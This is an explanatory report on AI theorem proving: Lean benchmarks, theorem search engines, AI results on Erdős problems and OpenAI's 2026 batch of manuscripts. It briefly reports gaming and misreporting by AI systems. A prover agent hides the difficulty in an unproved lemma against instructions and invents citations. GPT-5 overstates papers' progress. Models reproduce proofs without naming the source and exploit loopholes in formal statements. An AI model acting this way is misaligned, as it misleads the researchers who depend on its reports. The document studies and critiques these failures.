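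### How the other attempts failed

Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated partial proofs for a random sample of the problems that the full agent failed to solve. They found that the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. ByteDance tried to prevent the same problem by requiring at least three lemmas and using a judge for sketches.

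For several other problems, the best partial proofs relied on lemmas marked `sorry` that the agent described as established results in the literature. The team examined these results and found that the agent had invented them.

This is the evaluation's most direct evidence about dependence on papers, and it is ambiguous. An invented citation shows that the agent's plan needed a theorem it did not have, but not that a real paper contains one. A search tool would have exposed the invention sooner and saved some money, but the agent would still have lacked a proof. A case would support ByteDance's diagnosis if the agent had a sound plan and did not know of a published theorem that would complete it.

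The invented citations did not harm the results, because these files still contained `sorry`. In a prose proof, a reader would have had to notice that the cited theorem did not exist.

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agents succeed mainly in combinatorics, convex optimisation and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems often split into manageable parts. They consider problems that need extensive new theory further out of reach than most Erdős problems. Even so, the agent solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, one of them about fifteen years old.

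### Formal Conjectures and the need for a formal statement

A formal prover can attempt a problem only after someone has written it in Lean, and that requires a Lean definition of every object the problem mentions. Sometimes this is easy. One example in the contributors' guide to *Formal Conjectures* is the open question of whether e + π is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients:

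```lean
theorem foo : Transcendental ℚ (rexp 1 + π) := by
  sorry
```

Mathlib already defines everything on the first line, but to state a question about an object that one paper defines using notions from five others, someone must first formalize all of those definitions.

Google DeepMind released the open-source collection Formal Conjectures in May 2025. It now has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems and 2,923 are research problems with a known solution (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Conjectures*). Most of the rest are small tests that a definition behaves as it should. Contributors have written 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked, but Firsching and colleagues acknowledge that Mathlib's coverage still biases the collection. More than half of the statements are in number theory and combinatorics, and only 180 are in algebraic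 geometry. When DeepMind ran its agent, fewer than a third of the more than 1,200 catalogued Erdős problems had a Lean statement.

Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalisation has a similar filter. Its organisers ask for problems that can be stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of preparation.

Problems that pass this filter can still be hard. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state in Lean, but its proof depends on a large body of modern number theory. The collection also includes the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions of the equations with an external force can break down in finite time uses the collection's statement almost unchanged. This was a useful check because people who did not work on the proof had written the statement beforehand.

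The filter tilts the sample towards questions stated in elementary terms. Such a question sometimes has an elementary answer that everybody has missed, as the one about W(k) did. A question that takes several papers just to state is less likely to have a self-contained answer. So AlphaProof Nexus's nine successes and 344 failures provide little evidence about the areas where ByteDance's diagnosis should matter most.

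The solved problems in the collection are more informative in one way. Their proofs are in the literature and their statements are in Lean, yet the project has recorded a formal proof for only 1,234 of the 2,923. The other 1,689 don't need a new idea, only a Lean version of the published argument and of whatever it cites. Producing that is ByteDance's third task. Some of these problems may lack a formal proof only because nobody has seriously attempted one.

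#### Checking the statements

An open problem has no formal proof that could expose a bad translation, so mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements so far. Firsching and colleagues audited a fixed sample of 100 statements that were not open problems and found 14 unfaithful. Four of these were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim.

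Provers help find such errors. The Lean versions of problems 125 and 741 originally took "density" to mean natural density, which exists only if the share of numbers in a set approaches a limit. The full agent found proofs that relied on this reading. The maintainers then changed one problem to use lower density and part of the other to use upper density, and the agent solved the new versions too.

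Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can settle what it means. One problem on Ben Green's list of open problems is whether two spaces of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical calculations suggested a counterexample to the intended version, the team wrote the counterexample in Lean, and the agent proved that it worked.

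The collection set aside 100 open problems as a fixed benchmark. Early runs with modest budgets, including one of AlphaProof Nexus, solved none of them. Seventeen have since been reclassified as solved. Thirteen of these have a formal proof, one follows from another new result, and three turned out to have been settled already in the literature.

### ArXivLean

ArXivLean avoids most of the uncertainty about whether a problem has a proof at all, because its theorems come from papers that prove them. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe how they build a new edition every three months:

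1. A language model extracts new results with concise statements from recent papers.
2. The pipeline checks that each statement includes the assumptions in the paper and that earlier work does not already give the result.
3. A language model writes the statement in Lean.
4. One of the researchers, who has experience with Lean, compares it with the source and keeps it only if formalising the proof is a reasonable task.

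In a kissing arrangement, equal balls all touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. One theorem from the June edition is that in 12 dimensions there are infinitely many essentially different kissing arrangements of 840 balls. The theorem can be stated using only points, distances and a count. A paper can start from an arrangement of 840 balls that earlier authors constructed, but a prover has to construct one in its own file.

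A model receives the theorem in words and in Lean and must return a complete proof, which may include any number of lemmas. Comparator checks the proof. The model can run code and Lean but has no internet access, because it could find the proof in the public source paper. This also prevents it from reading the papers that the source cites. A benchmark that supplied the cited papers and withheld only the source would better match how mathematicians work.

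#### The latest scores

The September 2026 edition has 53 theorems. The table compares the scores with those on the same month's ArXivMath, a MathArena test whose questions come from recent papers and require only a final answer, such as a number or formula, without a proof.

| Model | ArXivLean | ArXivMath |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.2% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.6% | 87.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.8% | 91.5% |
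| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 64.2% |

Jana, Hoang and colleagues wrote in *AIPROVER* (October 2026) that no model proves more than 20% of ArXivLean. That is no longer true, since three of these four models score well above 20%. The claim comes from an earlier report, and the paper gives the benchmark's size as 41 theorems, which does not match the September edition. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the theorems have also changed, and models can now work in the coding tools their makers recommend.

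#### Why models fail on it

The scores alone do not separate missing definitions, missing cited theorems and hard arguments, but two observations help.

The top three models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 does best in Lean because it is better at coding. If so, some of the failures come from writing Lean rather than from the mathematics, which would match what experts found when they marked DeepSeek-R1's failed translations on FATE-H. The evidence is thin, though, because the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol is only six theorems out of 53.

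Without the reviewer's filter in step 4, models score close to zero, according to Dekoninck and colleagues. This filter is stricter than the one in Formal Conjectures because the reviewer considers the proof as well as the statement. A reviewer would presumably reject a theorem whose published proof relies on a large theory that nobody has formalised, and also one whose proof is self-contained but very long. The near-zero score is therefore consistent with ByteDance's diagnosis but does not establish it. It does mean that the 47% success rate applies only to new theorems that an expert already considered within reach of Lean, and that the rate on new theorems in general is far lower. Dekoninck and colleagues plan to relax the filter in later editions.

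## Finding earlier results: theorem search over arXiv and the Erdős problems

The first of ByteDance's three tasks is finding the relevant papers. Neither AlphaProof Nexus nor the models in ArXivLean could search the literature, so their scores measure only what provers can do without this step. A prover that does search must find a particular theorem whose hypotheses match the situation in the proof, not just a paper on the right subject.

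### Why a theorem is harder to find than a paper

Searching for a theorem can be difficult because a paper has a title, an abstract and named authors, while a theorem inside it may have only a number. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes several old theorems that answer questions by Paul Erdős but that mathematicians had overlooked.

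In Problem 515, Erdős asked about entire functions, which are functions of a complex variable that have a derivative everywhere. He wanted to know whether, for every such function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper implies that there is, but it mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. It studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. Setting F = λ·log|f| turns e^(−F) into Erdős's |f|^(−λ). The paper's definition of "subharmonic" also has to be checked, because log|f| is minus infinity wherever f is zero, and some definitions don't allow that value. The paper's definition does.

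Erdős Problem 1043 concerns a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1 and the region of the plane where |f| is at most 1. Erdős and two co-authors asked whether the projection of this region onto some straight line always has length at most 2. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, in a brief remark between two theorems in a paper. The published review of that paper does not mention the remark, and most of the argument for it is in an earlier paper in German.

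In Problem 750, Erdős asked for a network that needs infinitely many colours if points joined by a line must have different colours, but in which any m points include almost m/2 with no lines between them. The nearest published result is in a 1982 paper, which constructs, for any small ε, a network that needs infinitely many colours but in which any m points include at least (1 − ε)m that can be coloured with two. The larger colour group then contains at least (1 − ε)m/2 points with no lines between them. This gives part of what Erdős wanted, but a search for his wording would not find the paper.

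Mathematicians usually look for earlier results by following citations or guessing the right search phrase. Both can be difficult with the Erdős problems. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page collection of problems that about 700 later works cite, and the paper that solved Problem 490 is titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", which doesn't indicate its subject.

### Searching by meaning

Most new tools for finding theorems use embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

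cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Vectors used in practice contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the vector for a query is (3, 4), and the vectors for two theorems are (4, 3) and (4, −3). The cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for the first theorem and (12 − 12)/25 = 0 for the second, so the search ranks the first theorem higher. A search engine computes the vectors for its whole collection in advance, so each query requires only one new vector.

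Provers used this method to choose lemmas from Mathlib, a task called premise selection. According to *LeanSearch v2*, the ReProver system introduced it for Lean in 2023. At each step of a proof, ReProver compared the current goal with the theorems in the library and passed the closest matches to a language model, which proposed the next tactic.

Searching goal by goal can miss theorems that are useful only as part of a plan. *LeanSearch v2* gives the example of proving that, for every prime p, the polynomial (x^p − 1)/(x − 1) does not factor into smaller polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The textbook proof makes a substitution and applies Eisenstein's criterion. A much shorter proof in Lean uses three lemmas from distant parts of Mathlib. The first is the formula for a geometric sum, the second identifies the quotient as a "cyclotomic polynomial", and the third states that cyclotomic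 polynomials cannot be factored in this way. The word "cyclotomic" appears in neither the user's problem nor the goal.

To find such groups of lemmas, LeanSearch v2 has a language model draft an outline of the proof with a search query for each step. If the library does not support the outline, the model revises it, up to three times. On 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib, the system's first ten results contained 46.1% of the lemma groups that experts had marked as necessary. The best competing system of a similar kind found 38.0%, and the best premise-selection tool found 9.3%, although such tools are built to help with one goal at a time. In tests using the same simple proof loop, the prover succeeded on 20% of problems with LeanSearch v2, 16% with the next-best search engine and 4% with no search.

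Searches in ordinary prose have the same difficulty. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models are Mimetic Theorem Provers*, note that a search based on a theorem about Gaussian distributions may return other facts about Gaussian distributions when the proof needs the law of large numbers. So their system has a language model describe what makes the target theorem hard to prove and what each known theorem is good for, and also compares those descriptions.

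They tried this on 100 exercises from four textbooks, with experts grading the proofs. The model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 74 points out of 100 by itself, 83 with textbook passages from an ordinary embedding search, and 89 with passages from the improved search. In one exercise on sums of random variables, the helpful passage was the proof of a different theorem. The model copied its method of first proving convergence along a subsequence.

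Unlike ByteDance's experiment, this one keeps the model fixed while varying access to background text. It supports the idea that a lack of background can hold a prover back, but the background here was a textbook chapter, and DeepSeek-R1 is now almost two years old.

Short queries also make searches harder. *Lean Finder V2* reports that a typical query from a person or a coding agent is about 15 tokens long, while the descriptions used to train most Mathlib search engines are about 82. For example, one Mathlib theorem states that constant functions are even, meaning f(−x) = f(x). A search with a full description of the theorem ranks it first. The query "constant function invariant under input negation" means the same thing but ranks it seventh, because the query lacks the word "even". Lean Finder V2 is trained on more than 600,000 artificial short queries to reduce this effect. Anthropic's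 coding agent Claude Code proved 39.3% of FATE-H with it, against 36.0% with the next-best search engine. The difference is small, probably because an agent that gets poor results can rephrase its query or prove the lemma itself.

### A search engine for nine million theorems

Mathlib now has more than 400,000 theorems and definitions. The research literature is far larger, and much of it is on arXiv, a website where mathematicians post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, built a public search engine for 9.2 million statements. All but 0.5% come from arXiv, and the rest from seven other sources such as the Stacks Project. The engine works as follows:

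1. Programs extract every theorem, lemma, proposition and corollary from the source files of the papers. More than a third are lemmas, which titles and abstracts seldom mention.
2. A language model writes a "slogan" for each statement, a short description in English with no symbols.
3. An embedding model turns each slogan into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
4. When a user types a query, the engine embeds it, makes a fast rough comparison with the stored vectors, and orders the best candidates by cosine.
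5. A second model, called a reranker, can then read the query next to each of the top 100 slogans and reorder them.

Building the collection cost about $6,000. To test it, three research mathematicians wrote 111 queries describing theorems that they knew from memory. They did not see the slogans, so they could not copy their wording. Each query had one correct theorem. The main score is Hit@10, the share of queries for which the correct result is among the first ten:

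Hit@10 = (number of queries with the correct result in the top ten) / (number of queries)

Google Search and arXiv's own search return papers rather than theorems, so they could score only for finding the right paper.

| Search tool | Hit@10, theorem | Hit@10, paper |
|---|---|---|
| New engine with reranker | 0.432 | 0.613 |
| New engine without reranker | 0.387 | 0.505 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.252 | – |
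| ChatGPT 5.2 with web search | 0.180 | – |
| Google Search, arXiv pages only | – | 0.378 |
| arXiv's own search | – | 0.018 |

The engine with its reranker put the right theorem in the top ten for 48 of the 111 queries, Gemini for 28 and ChatGPT for 20. In this count, the chatbots got no credit when they found the right theorem but gave it the wrong number. The engine found the right paper for 68 queries, and Google for 42.

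The test favored the engine because Alexander and colleagues kept only queries whose target theorem was in its collection. Even with that advantage and experts' descriptions of the theorems, the engine missed more than half of them. Most of the queries were in algebraic geometry and analysis. ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are about a year old, and newer models may search better.

Search quality depends heavily on how the engine describes a theorem. With the smallest embedding model, slogans gave a Hit@10 of 0.189, compared with 0.090 for the raw formulas. Context also helps, because many theorems use notation from earlier pages and are hard to understand alone. On a smaller collection of 7,356 statements, Hit@10 was 0.658 when slogans were based on the theorem alone and 0.737 when they were also based on the paper's first section.

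*Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Its search engine builds a dependency graph of the statements in each document, then rewrites each statement to include the definitions it relies on, starting with statements that rely on no others. In the invented network example, the statement "every network in F is triangle-free" would come with its paper's definition of "triangle-free", meaning that no region of the drawing is bounded by a triangle. A reader could then see that Grötzsch's theorem does not apply.

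Matlas covers 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers published between 1826 and 2025, and from 1,900 textbooks. The solutions to Problems 515 and 1043 predate arXiv, which started in 1991, and an engine that covers only arXiv can find such results only if a later paper restates them. Ju and colleagues report no retrieval scores, so it is unclear how well Matlas finds what it contains. An early version helped an AI system settle an open conjecture by finding a key technical result.

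### Finding everything a proof needs

A proof usually depends on several earlier results, and a moderate score for each can mean a very low chance of finding them all. Suppose a proof needs five theorems, a search finds each with probability 1/2, the five searches are independent, and nothing can replace a missing theorem. The chance of finding all five is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

For an even chance of finding all five, each search would have to succeed about 87% of the time.

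In practice, an agent can search again. With three independent attempts per theorem, the chance of finding each one rises to 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%, and the chance of finding all five rises to about 51%. Repeated attempts are not fully independent, since an agent that misunderstands what it needs will probably misunderstand it again. But it may be able to prove a missing lemma or use a different theorem. The calculation mainly shows that repeated attempts matter a great deal, and a Hit@10 score does not measure their effect.

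Hit@10 also doesn't measure whether the theorem fits the proof. In *Re²Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this with 200 gaps from real papers. Each gap comes just before a citation that supplies a theorem for the next step. The model receives the setting and the last few proof steps before the gap. It must work out what is missing, write one Google Scholar query, open at most one result, and return a published theorem that closes the gap. Any suitable theorem counts, even if the paper cited a different one.

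The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 14 of the 200 (7.0%). In 13 of those cases, it used a different source from the original paper. In 83 cases, Grok 4 returned a statement that its source supported, but only seven of those statements were sufficient for the proof. Most of the 83 were about the right topic but had the wrong hypotheses or too weak a conclusion.

The limit of one query and one document is strict, and a less restricted agent would surely do better. But Lyu and colleagues also gave the models the cited paper when they could obtain it. Claude then closed 9 of 71 gaps (12.7%), and no other model did better than 7.5%. The limit on searching cannot explain these failures, because the models already had the right paper. A language model did the grading, which adds some uncertainty, though a human check rejected only three of 42 successes.

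This result adds a step to ByteDance's list. Between finding a paper and building on it, a prover has to pick the right theorem and check each of its hypotheses. The tested models date from around the start of 2026, so current ones may do much better.

### Erdős problems that were already solved

The Erdős problems test search differently, because the question is already written down and the only uncertainty is whether somebody has answered it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems on a website in 2023. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. According to The Decoder, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution.

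#### The October 2025 announcement

That month, GPT-5 found papers that already contained solutions to 10 Erdős problems, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, and Weil deleted it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, went to the other extreme and said the model had simply scraped answers off the internet.

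The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the searches, gave a full account a month later in the paper by Bubeck and colleagues. For every problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to look online for a solution despite the label. They began after the model's first attempt at Problem 339 found the solution, which users of the website had missed in their discussion of the problem. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and substantial partial results on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke never saw it invent a reference, although it sometimes exaggerated how much progress a paper had made.

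For several of these problems, the model also had to do some mathematics. It recognised that the theorem on subharmonic functions answers Problem 515, and it added the missing step about colour groups for Problem 750. For Problem 1043, it translated Pommerenke's German proofs and explained them so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

#### Proofs of problems that were not open

Two months later, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to prove Problem 333. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced that it was probably the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. Barreto asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully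 and said that this had happened to him twice.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several more problems, and Aristotle formalised them in Lean. One of these, Problem 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Lean can check whether such a proof is correct, but not whether the result is new. A search of research papers might also have missed the earlier solution, since it was in competition material.

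#### The Gemini study

In the largest study of this kind, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The system checked its own proposed solutions in prose to discard most of the bad ones, and human experts judged the rest for correctness and novelty. This process produced answers to 13 problems.

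In the revision of 5 February, the team counted five of these as apparently new and eight as already solved in the literature. It had just moved Problem 935 from the first group to the second, after concluding that Gemini had rediscovered a known result. By August, Quanta Magazine was reporting four as new and nine as old. The count of new solutions is still provisional, since it can only fall as people find more old papers.

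About two thirds of the 13 "open" problems that the system could answer had been solved before. Feng and colleagues conclude that the 13 were open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That conclusion doesn't extend to the other 687 problems, many of which may be hard.

The team also found it difficult to identify earlier literature and warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without naming the source. Bubeck and colleagues describe a likely example. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about an unpublished question on error-correcting codes, and after several wrong arguments it gave an elegant proof. Noga Alon had posted a paper containing the same proof nearly three years earlier. When somebody later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper. This suggests that a model may not look for a source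 it can find when it is asked for a proof.

#### How good the searches were

These cases show that, given a precise statement, a language model can recognise an answer in different vocabulary, in another language or in a remark in the middle of a paper. A person can then check the reference fairly quickly. The task in Re²Math is much harder because the model must first work out which theorem it needs. There, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly described the missing step in only 24% of cases before it searched.

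Failed searches are harder to interpret. After GPT-5's successes, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began recording on the website when a model found no solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call this a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution.

Later finds give a rough idea of how many published solutions the search missed. GPT-5 found ten in October 2025, and the Gemini study counted eight more among problems that were still listed as open afterwards. If those eight problems were on the site in October, as most probably were, then GPT-5's search found at most 10 of 18 solutions, or 56%. The true share is lower if other solutions have yet to be found. Problem 333, for example, was apparently still listed as open two months after the search, although its solution was in a paper by Erdős.

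## OpenAI's October 2026 release: proofs of open problems in ordinary mathematical language

A proof in prose can cite a published theorem in one line, whether or not Mathlib contains it. A language model that writes proofs this way skips much of the work that a formal prover has to do. But Lean doesn't check the citations, so a person has to confirm that each cited theorem exists, is true and covers the case. In 2026 OpenAI tried this approach on ten research questions and then on thousands.

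### First Proof

The ten questions came from First Proof, a challenge that eleven mathematicians posted on 5 February 2026. They released the results on 14 February, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The questions came from the mathematicians' own research, and the solutions were unpublished. A system with access to the literature could therefore look up the papers that a solution builds on, but not the solution itself. ArXivLean, by contrast, has to block models' access to both.

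OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct, with several others still under review. It had also believed its proof of problem 2 until the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians persuaded it otherwise. The organisers already knew the answer, whereas nobody knows the answer to an open problem in advance. OpenAI does not identify the faulty step, so it is unclear whether the error involves a cited result.

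OpenAI's staff also helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. They passed drafts back and forth between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI called the process less clean than a proper evaluation would need. The model was still in training. It could already solve problems 9 and 10 when the challenge appeared, and it solved problems 6 and 4 later, two days apart.

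### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model that worked with far less help. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The same model produced the company's September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents that result with a formal proof in Lean.

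The 372 problems are 9.3% of the 4,000 tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's own breakdown, in which the results fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried. Most of the results are general proofs, and 78 are counterexamples.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The average covers only the results, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for the roughly 3,600 problems on which it reported nothing.

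Two results did not follow the standard procedure. One is a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, and a person edited its write-up for readability. The other proves a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

#### Could the model look things up?

OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the model could search for papers while it worked. The company published prompts for only ten of the results, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning. A week earlier, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind every result. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure at all. Outsiders could not tell, for example, whether the model wrote each proof in one go or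 went back and forth with Lean.

This matters for ByteDance's diagnosis because the model may have found earlier results with a search tool or remembered them from training. If it had no search tool, finding papers is less important than ByteDance thought, at least for a model that has already read most of them. If it had one, the release is evidence that current models can search well enough for research. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two cases, because the model is not public.

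### Tracing the dependencies of two papers

The manuscripts themselves reveal more about how the results depend on other work. Two of the most important ones differ sharply in this respect.

#### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no procedure can do this for every equation. The same question about solutions in fractions remained open.

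The obvious way to attack the problem was to find an equation with a parameter t that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is a whole number. Adding a copy of this equation for each unknown in another equation would force those unknowns to be whole numbers. A procedure for deciding whether equations have solutions in fractions would then also work for whole numbers, where no such procedure can exist. Nobody has found such an equation, and according to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof doesn't use one.

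The 62-page proof depends on two other manuscripts from the same release. One is about "Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2", part of a conjecture that connects the symmetries among solutions of equations to functions called modular forms. The other proves a "2-converse" for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion.

An elliptic curve is a curve such as y² = x³ − 2. If you have one point on it whose coordinates are fractions, you can often find another by drawing a line. For example, the tangent at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000). Converse theorems help mathematicians use a calculation with a single prime number, here 2, to learn about how many such points a curve has.

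So a reader who checks all 62 pages has shown only that, if the two other manuscripts are correct and the proof uses them correctly, the answer to Hilbert's question for fractions is no. Nobody had confirmed either manuscript when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

The second paper's title includes one condition a checker would have to verify. "Rational two-torsion" means that the curve contains a point with y = 0 and a fraction for x. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has no such point, because y = 0 would require x³ = 2, and the cube root of 2 is not a fraction. The theorem therefore does not apply to this curve, and the Hilbert proof has to show that every curve it uses the theorem on has such a point. This is the same kind of check as the one on "triangle-free" in the invented network example.

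#### A zero-free strip for the zeta function

The other paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts of these zeros lie between 0 and 1, but within that strip they could exclude only a thin region along each edge, which narrows with distance from the real axis. The model's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Since the nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, none has a real part below 1/8 either.

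The new theorem implies that the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The theorem allows an error of about 10²¹ in the prediction, ignoring smaller factors, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would allow only about 10¹².

Leech and colleagues write that the paper proves a new sieve (a method for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of primes) and describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. A reader who doubts that the model used those methods correctly doesn't have to go through the papers that introduced them, because OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. A finished Lean proof cannot rely on a cited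 paper for any step, so unless the code adds an axiom or an extra hypothesis, Lean's kernel has checked everything the theorem needs.

Four other papers in the release cite this one, which is safe to do. The number theorist Frank Calegari commented that nobody had imagined proving so strong a partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with the company's model Claude. Calegari discusses this in a blog post, *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026).

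### Three withdrawals over one sign

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, which mathematicians study as a test case for the Hodge conjecture.

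The two dependent papers may contain no mistake of their own, but they relied on a paper that did. Ordinary papers carry the same risk, though they usually cite work that other people have read and used for years. The model's papers cited each other on the day they appeared. The Hilbert proof has the same structure, except that it depends on two unchecked papers instead of one.

Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs in the first four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, were withdrawn or needed repairs. This is a lower limit on the error rate, since four days is too short to read hundreds of technical papers. Constantin quotes a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem and doubted that OpenAI had properly checked all the results.

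None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. That is some evidence that formalising proofs catches such errors, as one would expect, since Lean rejects a step that relies on a wrong sign. But the three withdrawals share a cause, so they count as only one independent event, and the models or people who formalised the other papers may have left the more doubtful ones until later.

### Buzzard's tests for Lean code

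Papers with Lean code also need checking, as Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Buzzard thinks the code is valuable evidence once somebody has run certain tests on it. Some people instead assume that any paper with Lean code must be correct, while others dismiss such code altogether, because AI systems look for loopholes and because Lean recently had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had run all the tests by mid-November, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

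#### Does the formal statement match the paper?

The most basic test is to find the main theorem in the Lean code and compare it with the one in the paper. Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof.

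An expert spots that mistake quickly, but other statements are very long. Mathlib does not yet define all the objects in the Hodge conjecture, and one proposed Lean version needs more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture. Axiom's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. A faulty definition would probably have made the theorem false, and therefore impossible to prove.

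This argument works for a long classification, where a wrong definition of one group would most likely upset the whole list. It is much weaker for a statement that is accidentally too easy, like the version of Erdős Problem 124 that Aristotle proved.

#### Lech's conjecture

The mismatch is larger in some of OpenAI's papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and finds that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI supplied the code to go with the papers and never claimed that it stated every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

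Buzzard's example is Lech's conjecture, from 1960. It concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how badly behaved a shape is at a point. Every point on a smooth curve has multiplicity 1, but the curve y² = x³ has a sharp tip at the origin, where the multiplicity is 2. In algebra, a "local ring" describes a shape near one point. Some extensions of a local ring to a larger one are well behaved in a way mathematicians call flat. Lech conjectured that a flat extension never lowers the multiplicity.

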